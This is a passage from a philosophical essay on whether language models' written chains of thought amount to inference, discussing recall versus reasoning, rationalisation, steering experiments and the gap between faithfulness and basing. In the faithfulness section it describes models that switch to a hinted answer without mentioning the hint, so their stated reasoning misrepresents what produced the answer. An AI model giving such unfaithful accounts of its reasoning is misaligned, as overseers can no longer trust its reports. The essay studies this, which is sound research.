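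Most of the remaining benefit came from related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model listed the first nine and then named the tenth. The researchers extracted such facts from the chains, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with its reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also concludes that writing mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. In its tests, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 15 percent of facts they hadn't encoded.

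A written step can cause an answer through its content without being a premise for it. In the kings example, listing nine kings helps the model name the tenth more than filler of the same length does, so the list's content matters. But the nine names neither entail the tenth nor make it probable. They prompt recall, much as humming the start of a tune helps you remember the rest. A test that checks only whether content matters therefore cannot show that a step serves as a premise. Gottlieb and colleagues, who hold that language models only associate, would expect this effect.

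Recalling facts could also be part of an inference. If a model writes that the ninth king's only son succeeded him, and names the son, it has given a reason for its answer. To distinguish inference from association, an experimenter could change the son's name in the chain and see whether the answer changes to match. She could then keep the name but write that the son died before his father. This would remove the reason for the answer while leaving the names that could prompt it by association.

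### Reasons that come after the conclusion

People also give reasons for conclusions they have already reached. A mechanic hears an engine and immediately thinks a belt is loose. When asked why, she mentions the squeal and how it gets worse in the rain. Those clues may have led her to think of the belt, even though she put them into words only afterwards. But if she thought of it because the last three cars had loose belts, her explanation is a rationalisation. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects likewise gave plausible but false explanations of their own choices.

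When DeepSeek-R1 goes through four options after its answer is already predictable, its sentences might describe what produced the answer or only what usually justifies such answers. Finding that the model reached its answer early doesn't show which is true, but it does mean that researchers have to look for the basis of the answer in the earlier vectors.

A person can form a belief first and find the reasons that support it later. Suppose the mechanic guesses that the belt is loose, then opens the bonnet and sees that it is. If she later forgot why she had guessed, she would still believe it because of what she saw. Many philosophers would say that her belief is now based on the new evidence. A model's later steps could support its answer in the same way if they kept the answer in place when the earlier steps failed. In the example where researchers damaged the model's working and the model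 then followed a sound check, the check did something like this.

Buckner (2026), in *Chains-of-Thought, Inner Speech, and Artificial Epistemic Agency*, compares chains of thought with the words people say to themselves. He argues that both need interpretation, so neither directly shows what an inference was based on. That seems right, so a gap between a model's words and its computation can't by itself show that the model doesn't reason. He also suggests that both may help control what comes next, which fits the finding that plans and second thoughts have the most influence.

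### Faithfulness and basing

Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects the computation that produces the answer. Many tests of faithfulness compare only inputs and outputs. For example, an experimenter hints in a question that the answer is C. If the model switches to C without mentioning the hint, its chain of thought is unfaithful.

In July 2026, a speaker at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, contrasted this approach with the philosophers'. In the abstract, ICML's *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, the speaker objects that most work on faithfulness treats it as "a particular input-output profile". Philosophers are more interested in whether a thinker draws a conclusion because she construes her evidence in a certain way. The speaker grants that philosophers may overintellectualise inference, but recommends their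 richer notion to engineers who want machines that can calibrate themselves better. The speaker was almost certainly Cameron Buckner. He gave an invited talk at a workshop there, according to ICML's *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), and the abstract for his talk on inner speech nine days later opens with the same sentence.

Boppana and colleagues already use probes to look beyond inputs and outputs, but a probe that predicts the answer doesn't reveal how the model interprets its evidence. Faithfulness and basing can also occur without each other. The mechanic's belief may be based on the squeal even if she tells her customer a simpler story. And a chain could faithfully record that a list of kings brought another name to mind, even though the list is not a reason for the answer.

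Suppose a model's written chain of reasoning passed every causal test. The answer would not be fixed until the premises were written, and filler text could not replace them. Changing "mammals" to "fish" in a premise would change the conclusion as logic requires, while merely rewording the premise would leave the conclusion the same. If someone inserted an invalid step, the model would reject it. Such a chain would meet McCain's requirement that intervening on the reason changes the belief, and it would be hard to explain by association alone. McHugh and Way require only the right kind of causal dependence between a thinker's premises and conclusion, so they would have little reason to deny that this was inference, provided they accept that the conversation is a thinker that holds the premises.

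Boghossian would also want the model to take the premises to support the conclusion. The chain might contain the sentence "This follows from what I wrote above", but that would only be more text for the next forward pass to process. If the model needed that sentence to get from the premises to the conclusion, it would need something else to connect the sentence to them, and Carroll's regress would begin. Writing a premise down makes it available, but a forward pass still has to do whatever counts as drawing the conclusion, just as a person working on paper has to draw the conclusion herself.

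Zhao and colleagues found that they could make a model use a step it would otherwise have ignored by adding a certain direction to the step's vectors, and make it disregard a step by subtracting that direction. The direction may look like taking, but adding it also made models follow steps into which the researchers had inserted errors. It seems to control whether a step has an effect, not whether the model treats the step as a good one.

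So even a perfect chain of written reasoning would not satisfy the agential view as Boghossian states it, because he requires an act for which someone is responsible as well as a conclusion that depends on the premises. Melis explains taking partly by dispositions of the kind these tests measure, so his view would be easier to satisfy, but he also appeals to feelings of rightness. Buckner lists such feelings among the differences between people and current models, along with people's ability to make lasting changes to how they infer. A person who notices herself committing a fallacy can be more careful from then on, whereas a model with frozen weights may write "I should watch out for that" and repeat the mistake in its next conversation. Buckner regards these differences more as ambitious targets for near-term research than as limits in principle.
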